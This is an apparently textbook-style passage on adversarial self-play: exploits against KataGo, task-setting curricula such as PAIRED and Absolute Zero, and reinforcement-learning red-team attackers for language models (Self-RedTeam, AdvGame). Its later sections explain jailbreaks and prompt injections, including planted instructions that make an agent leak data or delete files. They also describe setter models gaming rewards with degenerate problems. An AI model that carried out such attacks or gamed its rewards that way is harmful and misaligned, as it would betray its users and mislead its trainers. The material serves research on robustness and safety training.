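Frozen copies of the exploiters stayed in the league, so the main agents had to keep defending against attacks on the flaws the exploiters had found. AlphaStar, which first learned to imitate human games, reached Grandmaster level and placed above 99.8 percent of ranked human players.

A population can reach a high rank and still have exploitable flaws. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates exploitability for several training methods by training a new opponent against each finished policy. League training and PSRO produced policies that were harder to exploit than those from single-player training. But the new opponent eventually won more than half its games against every policy, so none of the methods came close to an equilibrium.

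### Attacks on superhuman Go programs

Wang and colleagues ran the same kind of test on KataGo, whose training by then amounted to more than 15,000 GPU-days. They froze KataGo as the "victim" and trained a separate program, the adversary, only to beat it. The adversary used AlphaZero's training method with two changes. It learned only from its own moves, and its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The attackers could query that network but not see its weights.

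A randomly initialized adversary loses almost every game to a strong program, so it learns very slowly. Self-play provides a curriculum automatically, but Wang and colleagues built one by hand, training the adversary first against early versions of KataGo, then later ones, and finally ones that searched more deeply. Search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move.

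The first adversary trained for 20.4 GPU-days, or 0.13 percent of KataGo's training compute, and won 99.9 percent of its games against KataGo playing without search. It tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the scoring rules still favoured the adversary. Wang and colleagues then prevented KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

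A second adversary, trained against the repaired program, found a deeper flaw. It lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and captures them all. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 percent until shortly before the capture, often until the move before. This cyclic attack won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games against the original KataGo at 4,096 visits, a search level at which Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. More search helped KataGo only partly. At 10 million visits, which can take more than an hour per move on good home hardware, the adversary still won 72 percent of 50 games.

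The adversary beats KataGo and KataGo beats professionals, but the adversary is a bad Go player that loses even to human amateurs. Wang and colleagues point out that this is a cycle among real players. Czarnecki and colleagues had predicted that cycles become rare among the strongest strategies. That may still be true of the strategies they sampled, but a strong program can lose to a weak opponent trained to beat it.

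An equilibrium player who takes each colour equally often would win at least half its games on average. KataGo won about 3 percent of its games against this adversary, so its exploitability is at least about 47 percentage points out of a possible 50. Self-play made KataGo very strong against most opponents without making it hard to exploit.

Other programs share the flaw. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1 percent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the adversary's strategy from its games and, without computer help, won more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The researcher won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a handicap that would let a professional beat practically any opponent.

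Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defenses. The first came from KataGo's developers, who from December 2022 started a small share of self-play games, at first 0.08 percent, from positions in which the cyclic attack was under way. The second was a nine-round arms race. In each round, the defender trained partly against the latest attacker until it stopped improving, and then the attacker trained against the new defender. For the third, Tseng and colleagues trained a program from scratch with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points on the board directly, in place of KataGo's convolutional network, which gradually combines information from small neighbourhoods.

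The table shows how newly trained attackers performed against each defense. The last column gives the compute used to train the attacker, including any earlier attacker it started from, as a share of the compute used to train the victim. Tseng and colleagues estimated that KataGo's original training used more compute than Wang and colleagues had estimated, so the first attack's share is 10 percent here, compared with about 14 percent in the earlier paper.

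| Victim | Victim's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022, no defense | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| KataGo in 2022, no defense | 10,000,000 | 72% | 10% |
| KataGo in December 2023, trained on attack positions | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo in December 2023, trained on attack positions | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo in May 2024, trained on attack positions | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
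| Defender after nine rounds | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Defender after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

Every defense worked against the attack it had trained on. After the first few months of KataGo's adversarial training, for example, the original cyclic adversary won none of 50 games at 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days, and it won 47 percent of 400 games at 4,096 visits with a slight variation of the same attack. Tseng and colleagues also found a new "gift" attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and the rule against repeating a position then stops it from recapturing. This attack won 91 percent of games at 512 visits, as the table shows, but it won less often when KataGo searched more.

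The arms race shows that progress against past opponents can be misleading. With at least 16 visits, each defender usually beat every earlier attacker, and attackers in turn beat every earlier defender. Cross-play between the rounds would have shown steady improvement and no cycling. But an attacker that had not trained against any of the intermediate defenders won 81 percent of games against the final defender at 512 visits, though only 4 percent at 4,096. The final defender was also a weaker player in general, losing 66 percent of its games to the original KataGo at 4,096 visits. Finding attacks took 18 times as much compute as defending against them.

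The vision transformer result shows that the convolutional design did not cause the flaw. It is weaker evidence that such programs can be attacked with little compute, because the attacker used more than four times as much compute as the victim, whose own training was brief. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) reports that a later design combining both kinds of network cut the original cyclic adversary's average success from 70.44 to 23.91 percent. However, that test used an existing adversary, and KataGo's defenses also looked good until someone trained a new one.

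Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the mistake. A program that plays only against an opponent of equal strength that reasons the same way may never explore the positions it misjudges, because its opponent misjudges them too. They did not test this explanation, and a general weakness of deep learning would also fit the results. The mistake is not hard to correct in principle, since a human amateur can stop a cyclic attack by capturing the small group inside the ring in time.

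They suggest trying PSRO or DeepNash, a program that learned the board game Stratego with a method designed to approach an equilibrium. This family of methods has some support from a much smaller game, Liar's Poker, which involves bidding and bluffing. The program in *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) learned it with the same kind of method, and the researchers froze the program at successive stages and trained opponents to exploit it. In a small three-player version of the game, these opponents earned an average reward of about 1.0 against the program after 10,000 training steps, and steadily less against later versions. KataGo's developers would want to see the same trend, but whether it would hold in a game as large as Go is unknown.

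### Language models that play themselves

Some developers of language models use self-play for its curriculum and care little about winning the game, hoping that the reasoning the model learns while playing will help it with other problems. In *SPIRAL* (2025, presented at ICLR 2026), Liu, Yu and colleagues trained models on three simple games and then tested them on mathematics and science questions. The games were tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (a form of poker with very few cards) and a negotiation game. One model played both sides, writing out its reasoning before each move. At the end of the game, each side received 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw.

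A reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss can depend as much on a player's role as on how well it plays. If the first player in tic-tac-toe wins 70 percent of games and loses the rest, its average reward is 0.4. Liu and colleagues correct for this by keeping a running average of the reward for each role in each game and subtracting it from each new reward. A win then gives the first player 0.6 and the second player 1.4, while a loss gives them −1.4 and −0.6 respectively. Without this correction, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and its score on the reasoning tests fell from 44 to 40 percent.

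The table gives average scores on eight reasoning tests, including competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. For comparison, Liu and colleagues trained each model to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model, Qwen3-32B.

| Model | Before training | After imitating expert games | After self-play on three games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
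| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

Self-play raised every model's average, although the training contained no mathematics or science questions. One game was enough for most of the gain, since Kuhn poker alone raised the smallest Qwen model to 43.4. The three base models, which had not yet learned to follow instructions, gained 8 to 10.5 points, while the two models with further training gained 2 points or less. This is plausibly because self-play partly taught the base models to use abilities they already had, for example by writing out longer reasoning, which the other two had already learned to do.

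To find out whether the opponent mattered, Liu and colleagues repeated the training with three fixed opponents. Training against random moves caused the model's performance to collapse. Against two fixed language models, Mistral-Small-3 and Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite, the model improved at first and then levelled off, and it gained less on the tests than it did with self-play. Liu and colleagues conclude that the adaptive curriculum caused the difference.

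Liu and colleagues also cite win rates, which are harder to interpret and weaker evidence than the difference in test scores. The self-play model won 50 to 52 percent of games against its own copy from 16 training steps earlier, while the model trained against Gemini went from winning none of its games to winning 62.5 percent. Liu and colleagues take the first result as a sign of continued learning and the second as a sign that the model was exploiting a static opponent. But a model that cycled through strategies without getting stronger would also keep a small edge over its recent copies, and a model that was improving would also win more often against a fixed opponent.

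A win rate against one opponent can be a poor measure of strength. Liu and colleagues trained specialist models on one game each, then tested them on Pig Dice, a game of chance that was new to all of them. The negotiation specialist won 98.6 percent of games against Gemini-2.0-Flash but only 1.1 percent against the other two specialists.

These controls show that the model learned more from a changing opponent than from fixed ones, and more from reinforcement learning through play than from imitating games. They do not separate the effect of opposition from that of practice, because every reinforcement-learning run used a competitive game. Separating them would require training a model the same way on puzzles of rising difficulty, with no opponent. Liu and colleagues cite ViGaL, a 2025 project in which a model that practised visual games on its own also got better at mathematics, so opposition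 is probably not necessary for this kind of transfer.

Other work has evaluated self-play only by results in the games themselves. *Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games* (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on six games. The model improved more through self-play than by imitating successful games, and it won an average of 54.76 percent of its games against GPT-4. These results show progress against an outside opponent but do not measure whether the skill transfers to anything else. People created the games in both projects, whereas *GameSmith* (2026) extends zero-sum self-play to synthesised games.

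## Adversaries that set tasks, and why they choose impossible ones

The rules of Go prevent a player from making the game unwinnable for the opponent before it starts. Some training methods lack this protection because one model, the setter, writes the task that another model, the solver, must complete. The setter may place the walls of a maze, plant a bug in a program or write a mathematics problem. Some possible tasks have no solution, and if the setter is rewarded when the solver fails, those tasks earn it the highest reward.

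### What a setter earns from an impossible task

In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) had one neural network place an agent, a goal and up to 50 wall blocks on a 13-by-13 grid. A second network controlled the agent, which had to find the goal while seeing only a 5-by-5 patch of the grid. When the first network's reward was the negative of the agent's score, it built mazes with unreachable goals. Something similar happened with a simulated hopping robot when an opposing network applied forces to its joints. The researchers raised the limit on these forces over the first 300 rounds of training. After that, the opposing network was strong enough to make hopping impossible, and the robot's reward fell to zero and stayed there.

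Suppose the solver scores 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the setter gets the negative of the solver's score. An impossible task earns the setter 0, the most it can get. The solver also scores 0 whatever it does, so neither can gain by changing its strategy alone. Any solver, expert or untrained, is therefore in Nash equilibrium with a setter that always sets impossible tasks. Training can reach such an equilibrium exactly without improving the solver.

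Reinforcement learning can't improve a solver when every attempt fails. The failures don't help an overseer either, because a much better solver would have failed too. A question with no right answer is just as useless, and attackers that win by eliciting gibberish from a language model exploit a similar flaw in the reward.

### Paying the setter for regret

The main fix is to reward the setter for the solver's regret, which here means the best score any solver could get on the task minus the score this solver gets. (Regret means something different in no-regret algorithms.) An example with three mazes and invented success rates shows the difference.

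| Maze | Current solver's success rate | Best possible success rate | Setter's zero-sum reward | Setter's regret reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial (a straight corridor) | 1.0 | 1.0 | −1.0 | 0 |
| Learnable (a winding path) | 0.3 | 0.9 | −0.3 | 0.6 |
| Impossible (a walled-in goal) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The zero-sum reward is highest for the walled-in goal, while the regret reward is positive only for the winding path, which is also the only maze on which the solver can improve. If practice raises the solver's success rate there to 0.8, the regret falls to 0.1, and the setter can get a higher reward by finding another maze that the solver fails but a better solver could solve. Under the zero-sum reward, the same progress only lowers the setter's reward for the winding path.

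Regret also changes which solver training favours. Dennis and colleagues give an example with two environments, where one solver scores 0 in both and another scores 100 in the first and −1 in the second. Training for the best worst-case score picks the first solver, which achieves nothing, because its worst score is 0 instead of −1. Training for the smallest worst-case regret picks the second, because its regret is never more than 1, while the first solver's regret reaches 100. They also prove that if all successes score well above all failures, and some solver succeeds on every solvable task, then any solver with the smallest worst-case regret also succeeds on every solvable task.

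### PAIRED, step by step

Nobody has the best possible solver for every task, so regret is hard to compute. The method of Dennis and colleagues, called Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design (PAIRED), uses a second agent as a stand-in. The protagonist is the agent that the developer wants to train, and the antagonist is the setter's ally. Each round has four steps:

1. The setter builds a maze.
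2. The protagonist and the antagonist each attempt it several times.
3. The program estimates regret as the antagonist's best score minus the protagonist's average score.
4. Reinforcement learning updates all three networks. The setter and the antagonist receive the regret as their reward, and the protagonist receives it with a minus sign.

A maze that neither agent can solve has an estimated regret of zero. The scoring rule also favours easy mazes. An agent that reaches the goal scores 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken ÷ steps allowed). With 250 steps allowed, an antagonist that arrives after 25 steps scores 0.91, and one that arrives after 200 scores 0.28. If the protagonist fails both mazes, the shorter one gives the setter a higher reward. The best maze for the setter is therefore the easiest one that the protagonist can't yet solve, and the setter has to find harder mazes as the protagonist improves.

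The mazes began with few blocks and short paths and gradually became more complex. The researchers then tested the trained agents on unfamiliar mazes designed by a person, with ten attempts for each of five training runs. PAIRED's agents solved a maze called Labyrinth in 40 percent of attempts and one called Maze in 18 percent. Agents trained against a zero-sum setter solved Labyrinth in 10 percent of attempts and never solved Maze, and agents trained on randomly placed blocks solved neither. Training against the zero-sum setter produced little skill that transferred to the new mazes.

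In theory, PAIRED is still a zero-sum game, but the payoff is regret and the protagonist faces the setter and the antagonist as a team. Dennis and colleagues use the minimax theorem to show that at equilibrium the protagonist has the smallest possible worst-case regret. Their proof assumes that the setter and the antagonist respond as a single player. Without this assumption, the game has a useless equilibrium in which the protagonist and the antagonist are identical and the setter builds only impossible mazes. None of the three can gain by changing its strategy alone, however bad the protagonist and the antagonist are.

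Training can get stuck in a similar way. In an alternative design, the setter decided square by square what to put on the grid. Agents trained this way solved mazes with paths only about 2 steps long, compared with about 15 in the main design. The researchers suspect that the untrained setter built mostly impossible mazes, so the agents learned nothing and the regret gave the setter no signal.

The agents that learned to solve the longest paths came from a version that was not zero-sum, in which only the setter trained on regret and both agents trained on their ordinary maze scores. Regret is a noisy reward for an agent because it also depends on the other agent's performance. However, the agents tested on human-designed mazes did train on regret, so the evidence does not favour one version for every purpose.

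### Where estimated regret goes wrong

The accuracy of PAIRED's regret estimate depends on how well its antagonist performs. If the antagonist and the protagonist both solve the winding path 30 percent of the time, the difference between their average scores is zero, so a learnable maze gets the same estimate as an impossible one.

Using the antagonist's best attempt hides this problem but doesn't solve it. Suppose both agents succeed with probability *p* and each success scores 1. The better of two antagonist attempts then succeeds with probability 2*p* − *p*², and subtracting the protagonist's average, *p*, leaves *p*(1 − *p*). For two equally good agents, the estimate measures how inconsistent they are rather than how far they are from the best possible solver. It is still zero for impossible mazes, where *p* = 0.

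Later methods, such as those in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022), drop the antagonist and estimate regret from the agent's own predictions. One common estimate is the highest score the agent has ever had on a level (one generated environment) minus the score it currently predicts for itself. In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) tested two such estimates on 2,500 levels of a simulated robot-navigation task, spread evenly from levels the agent never solved to levels it always solved. The estimate based on the highest score had no correlation with *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the agent's success rate, and rose slightly with *p*. The other had a weak correlation but was so noisy that it often favoured levels the agent had already mastered. Such estimates steer training towards trivial tasks, whereas a zero-sum setter steers it towards impossible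 ones. Exact regret worked well where the researchers could compute it, so they attribute the problem to the estimates rather than to regret itself.

They proposed using *p*(1 − *p*) itself, which they call learnability. It is the chance that an attempt succeeds, giving the agent something to learn from, multiplied by the room left for improvement. By default, their method runs the agent on 5,000 random levels every 50 updates and keeps the 1,000 with the highest learnability. Half of the training levels come from this set and half are new random ones. The method beat the regret-based methods in four test domains, and *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) has since adopted the same score.

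Learnability is zero for every level that the agent never solves, so a level that the best solver could complete 90 percent of the time scores the same as an impossible one. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, therefore still see a use for regret. They argue that existing regret estimates miss challenging levels, and their new estimate finds more of them.

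### Language models that write their own problems

In SPIRAL, people wrote the games that the language models played. Other developers let a model write its own exercises, and their papers call the model in that role a proposer, a challenger or a conjecturer.

*Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested the plain zero-sum game. A model with 3 billion parameters wrote instructions and then followed them, while a separate reward model scored the answers. The model's reward was this score when it acted as solver, and the negative of the average score when it acted as setter. With these rewards, one instruction the setter wrote after 500 rounds was to explain how Montessori classrooms differ from traditional ones in their approach to project-based learning. One it wrote after 1,000 rounds called for a working submarine that could dive to 100 metres with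 only a 12-litre scuba tank of air.

Some runs degenerated into what Kuba and colleagues call "adversarial nonsense". With one reward model, the solver began answering most requests in Python, whether or not this helped. The researchers fixed the game by having the original model rate the quality of each exchange and adding this rating to both players' rewards, which made the game "no longer zero-sum". Training could then continue more or less indefinitely.

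The repair mainly improved stability and hardly changed the test results. Judged by GPT-4o, the zero-sum version beat the original model on 40.1 percent of test instructions, the repaired version on 40.6 percent, and a model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning on existing data on 40.9 percent. The original model would beat itself a third of the time, with the rest split between ties and losses. A zero-sum setter can therefore be useful for a while, at least with the penalty that both versions used to keep the model close to its starting point.

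In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a model writes short programs with inputs, then has to predict a program's output, find an input that produces a given output, or reconstruct a program from examples. As setter, the model earns 1 − *s*, where *s* is the share of attempts that succeed, except that when *s* is 0 it earns 0 instead of 1. As solver, it earns *s* on average, leaving aside penalties for wrong or badly formatted answers. The two rewards add up to 1 whenever at least one attempt succeeds. When none do, both are 0, so setter and solver share an interest in avoiding impossible tasks.

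The setter does best with tasks that are hard but regularly solved, rather than the almost unsolvable ones the formula appears to favour, because the solver makes only a limited number of attempts. With eight attempts at a task whose true success rate is *p*, all of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)⁸, so the setter's expected reward is (1 − *p*) − (1 − *p*)⁸. This is 0.07 at a success rate of 1 percent, peaks at 0.65 at about 26 percent, and falls to 0.50 at 50 percent.

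The system also runs every program twice and discards those that crash or give different outputs, which removes most ill-posed tasks. Training raised the average of coding and mathematics scores from 35.0 to 40.7 for a model with 3 billion parameters, from 40.2 to 50.4 for one with 7 billion, and from 40.1 to 53.3 for one with 14 billion. The 7-billion model's mathematics score rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although it had practised only on code. The smallest model's scores on tests resembling its training tasks levelled off after about 200 training steps.

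*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses no outside answer checker. The solver answers each question many times, and its most common answer counts as correct. If *a* is the share of attempts that give this answer, the setter's reward is 1 − 2|*a* − 1/2|, according to *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026). The reward is 0 when the solver always gives the same answer and 1 when half its attempts give the most common answer. This rewards disagreement among the solver's answers, which is not quite the same as difficulty. A question with two reasonable readings that split the answers evenly gets the full reward, even though it has no single right answer.

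R-Zero raised a 4-billion-parameter model's scores by more than 6 points in mathematics and more than 7 in general reasoning. But according to *R-Diverse* (2026), its performance typically levels off or declines after three rounds and drifts back towards that of the untrained model. One likely reason is that the solver increasingly trains on wrong answers. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) compared the solver's majority answers with human-verified answers. When the setter explored freely, the share of correct majority answers fell from 83 percent in the first round to 65 percent in the fifth, and the solver's mathematics score peaked at 69.5 percent in round three. Steering the setter towards the solver's diagnosed weaknesses raised the peak to 72.3 percent and delayed it to round five, but the score still fell to 71.4 percent by round seven.

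Repetition may also contribute to the early stagnation. *R-Diverse* finds that the setter's questions can look varied while exercising the same few skills. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) attributes the stagnation to the absence of outside rules, like those of a board game, that would independently confirm that a question is difficult. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) supports the view that outside checks matter most. It tested seven combinations of setter reward, solver reward and checking on two kinds of programming task. Without the check that decides which tasks enter training, the models collapsed irreversibly, whatever the rewards.

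### Difficult tasks that teach nothing

A setter rewarded for intermediate difficulty can still earn that reward without teaching the solver much. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, trained a model to plant bugs in real software and then repair them. They point out that a setter could make a program fail at random and scramble the code so thoroughly that the solver could never find the cause. The setter could then hold the solver's success rate wherever its own reward was highest, and the solver could not change that rate. A less capable setter could keep posing long multiplications and add digits as the solver improved. The difficulty would stay at the ideal level, but the solver would learn only multiplication.

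*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports a milder version of this in practice. A 7-billion-parameter solver tried to prove 3,323 mathematical statements in the proof-checking language Lean. For each unproved statement, the setter wrote a related, easier one. The setter earned 1 − *s*, or nothing if all attempts failed or the problem was among the easiest 30 percent. Over a long run, it learned to write statements that joined many alternatives with "or". More than 80 percent of its problems eventually took this form, compared with fewer than 10 percent of the original statements, and their conclusions grew to nearly ten times the usual length. The solver became able to prove more of these problems, but this did not help it prove the original statements.

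Bailey and colleagues multiplied the setter's reward by a rating from a third model, the Guide, which favoured clear problems relevant to the unproved statement. The setter's problems then stayed close to the originals in length and form. Using fitted curves, the researchers estimated that the solver would eventually prove 67.1 percent of statements with the Guide and 65.5 percent without it. This 1.6-point gap is small, and they treat differences below 1.1 points with caution. A setter that had no Guide and never saw the unproved statements did worse. It wrote many difficult problems, but the solver ended up no better than one trained without a setter.

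After 200 rounds, the guided 7-billion-parameter model had proved more of the statements than a 671-billion-parameter version could in four attempts at each. But it had made more than a thousand attempts at each statement by then, so this doesn't show that it is the stronger prover.

The setters behind these gains were no longer playing a zero-sum game with the solver, and it is less clear how much the remaining opposition contributed. Wei and colleagues gave their setter a reward of 1 − 1.8*s* for a valid bug, where *s* is the share of repair attempts that succeeded. The reward was −0.8 if all or none of the attempts succeeded, and −1 if the bug failed automatic checks. The model gained 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, and did better than the same model trained on problems that people had written or curated. But the outcome hardly changed when the researchers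 rewarded the setter only for passing the checks and ignored the solver's results. They suspect that a single success rate is too noisy for the setter to learn from. Training on a fixed stock of bugs from earlier self-play did worse, so the solver did benefit from a fresh supply of valid tasks.

*Direct Self-Evolving Optimization* (2026) accordingly leaves the setter untrained and updates only the solver. But results in Lean suggest that training the setter helps. When Bailey and colleagues froze their setter, the solver soon mastered the kinds of problem the setter could write and ran out of useful practice. It still did better than a solver with no setter, but worse than one whose setter kept learning, even without the Guide.

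## Red-team models trained against the models they attack

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before hostile people do. Red-teamers of language models look mainly for jailbreaks and prompt injections. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to help with something its developer trained it to refuse, such as writing malware. A prompt injection is an instruction that gets a model to disobey the people it is working for. In a direct injection, the person typing to the model tries to override the developer's rules. In an indirect one, an outsider plants the instruction in something the model will read, such as an email or a web page. If the model can send messages or run programs, the injection may cause it to leak private data or delete files.

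Human red-teamers can't write enough attacks for training, and a model trained on a fixed collection of attacks tends to learn to resist those and few others. Developers have therefore begun to train attacker models by reinforcement learning, often while the defender is learning too. Like the task-setters of the last section, these attackers write the prompt and are rewarded when the other model fails. They cannot write a prompt that has no safe answer, because the defender can always refuse. But a defender that refuses everything is useless, so much of the design work goes into preventing that.

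### One round of the game

In Self-RedTeam, the method of *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, one language model plays both attacker and defender. Each round has five steps:

1. The program picks a seed, a short request that is either harmful or harmless but similar in form to a harmful one.
2. As attacker, the model rewrites the seed. It disguises a harmful request, or makes a harmless one look suspicious.
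3. As defender, the model answers the rewritten prompt without seeing the attacker's reasoning.
4. A separate judge model, WildGuard, decides whether the prompt was harmful, whether the answer was harmful, and whether the answer was a refusal.
5. These three labels set a reward for each role, and reinforcement learning updates the model in both.

The defender's reward has two parts. It gains or loses one stake depending on whether its answer was harmless, and another depending on whether it refused when it should have and answered when it should have. The attacker receives the same amount with the sign reversed. With both stakes set to 1, the rewards are:

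| Judge's label for the prompt | Defender's response | Defender's reward | Attacker's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | 2 | −2 |
| Harmful | Harmless answer | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful | Harmful answer | −2 | 2 |
| Harmless | Harmless answer | 2 | −2 |
| Harmless | Refusal | 0 | 0 |
| Harmless | Harmful answer | 0 | 0 |

Two smaller rewards are not zero-sum. Both roles are rewarded for writing in the required format, and the attacker is also rewarded for keeping the seed's intent, so that a harmful seed stays harmful after rewriting.

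### What the equilibrium theorem proves

The theorem behind Self-RedTeam uses a simpler payoff. A reward model gives each pair of prompt and answer a score *r* between −1 and 1. An unsafe answer scores −1, a safe one scores 0 or more, and a refusal scores 0 because it is safe but unhelpful. The defender maximizes the average score and the attacker minimizes it. Under the theorem, if the two reach a Nash equilibrium, the defender's answer to every possible prompt is safe.

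To prove this by contradiction, suppose the equilibrium defender gave an unsafe answer to some prompt *p*. An attacker that always sent *p* would then give the defender a score of −1. The equilibrium attacker must do at least as well, since otherwise it would switch to sending *p*, so the defender's average score at equilibrium would be −1. But the defender could score 0 against any attacker by refusing everything, so the pair was not at equilibrium.

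The argument treats the defender as always giving the same answer to the same prompt, whereas language models choose their words partly at random. Suppose the defender answers *p* unsafely with probability *q*, and its safe answers to *p* score *s* on average. The equilibrium then guarantees only that the average score on *p* is not negative:

(1 − *q*)*s* − *q* ≥ 0, so *q* ≤ *s*/(1 + *s*).

The defender is never unsafe if all its safe answers are refusals (*s* = 0), but up to half of its answers to *p* could be unsafe if its safe answers are perfect (*s* = 1). On prompts that the equilibrium attacker sends, the defender would score higher by replacing any unsafe answers with refusals, so the gap concerns prompts that this attacker never sends but a stranger might.

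The proof depends on how refusal is scored. If a reward model punished refusal as heavily as a harmful answer, the defender would have no safe fallback and the theorem would fail. With refusal scored at 0, a useless defender that refuses everything can satisfy the theorem. Suppose the attacker always sends a request to which no safe answer scores better than a refusal. Neither the attacker nor this defender can gain by changing its own strategy, so this is an equilibrium, and every answer in it is safe.

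"Safe" in the theorem also means safe according to the reward model, so an equilibrium defender may give a harmful answer if the reward model rates it as safe. The rewards actually used in training allow a similar failure, as the last row of the table shows. When the two stakes are equal, a harmful answer to a prompt that the judge labeled harmless lowers the defender's reward no more than a refusal would.

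The researchers treat the extra rewards for format and intent as constraints on what each player may do. So even if training reached the equilibrium, the guarantee would cover only attackers that respect those constraints.

### Results from a moving attacker

The experiments support the method better than the theorem does. For comparison, the researchers also trained an attacker against a frozen defender. Self-RedTeam's attacks were 17.8 percent more diverse than that attacker's, as measured by numerical summaries of their meaning. When GPT-4o sorted the attacks into 35 known tactics, 86.3 percent of those aimed at the frozen defender used a single tactic, while no tactic accounted for more than 30 percent of Self-RedTeam's. A frozen defender never learns to resist an attack that works, so training doesn't push the attacker to find others, much as training against a fixed discriminator doesn't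 push a GAN's generator toward variety.

The defender also improved. The table shows attack success rates, in percent, for Qwen2.5-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model, on four collections of stored jailbreaks. Both trained versions also received ordinary harmless requests during training, to preserve their conversational ability.

| Test | Before training | Trained on fixed attacks | Self-RedTeam |
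|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | 74.2 | 50.5 | 37.2 |
| WildGuardTest | 16.9 | 12.2 | 8.0 |
| HarmBench | 13.1 | 8.4 | 6.4 |
| DAN | 21.7 | 10.4 | 10.6 |

The moving attacker improved three of the four results and made no difference to the fourth. Without the ordinary practice, self-play lowered the WildJailbreak rate further, to 27.2 percent, but the model's score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of how well it follows instructions, fell from 36.9 to 21.0.

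Results against attacks that adapt to the defender varied. Training reduced the success rates of two automated methods against the 14-billion-parameter model, PAIR from 21.8 to 10.8 percent and AutoDAN from 17.0 to 10.5 percent. X-Teaming, in which GPT-4o plans an attack over several turns of conversation, still succeeded 66 percent of the time, down from 76 percent, even though the defender's rate of harmless answers against its own attacker had settled near 100 percent during training.

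Most of the evidence suggests that the defender became safer rather than just learning to get good scores from WildGuard. Attack success also fell when other judges did the scoring, including GPT-4o and a classifier made for HarmBench, and a version trained with a different judge improved on the same tests.

### The case against a zero-sum reward

Paulus and colleagues object to both the zero-sum reward and the shared model. They argue that the reward lets the attacker win by provoking gibberish, and that the defender it trains will not be robust. They also argue that sharing one set of weights mixes the two roles, because a model that can write harmful attacks when asked is already an unsafe defender, while a safe defender may refuse to write attacks at all. In their own work, the safety-trained version of Llama 3.1 refused to generate attacks, so they used a version with its safeguards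 removed.

AdvGame trains two separate models with swapped rewards. A judge compares two answers to the same prompt instead of grading each one. If the seed prompt was harmful, the defender is rewarded for the answer that better deflects the request by offering safe information on a related subject. If the seed was harmless, it is rewarded for the more compliant answer. The attacker writes two versions of each seed. On a harmful seed, the version that drew more compliance wins, and on a harmless seed, the version that drew more deflection wins. Gibberish counts as neither compliance nor deflection, so the attacker gains nothing by provoking it. A rewrite that changes the seed's meaning loses automatically.

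Paulus and colleagues compared the methods on Qwen2.5-7B. The table gives attack success rates in percent. The first two rows are for stored attacks, and the others are for attacks that adapt to each defender.

| Attack | Before training | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, stored | 31.6 | 16.8 | 4.7 |
| WildJailbreak, stored | 69.6 | 41.1 | 8.5 |
| PAIR, which refines readable prompts | 45.0 | 37.2 | 7.2 |
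| TAP, which searches over readable prompts | 48.8 | 40.3 | 10.0 |
| GCG, which searches for unreadable strings | 61.6 | 23.4 | 25.3 |
| AdvGame's own attacker, ten tries | 55.6 | 40.9 | 11.3 |

AdvGame did far better than Self-RedTeam against readable attacks, the kind it trained on, but slightly worse against GCG, which needs access to the model's weights. The training also reduced helpfulness, by an amount that varied between models. The Qwen defender still answered 94.4 percent of WildJailbreak's harmless requests, but the Llama defender answered only 69.9 percent, down from 98.8 percent before training.

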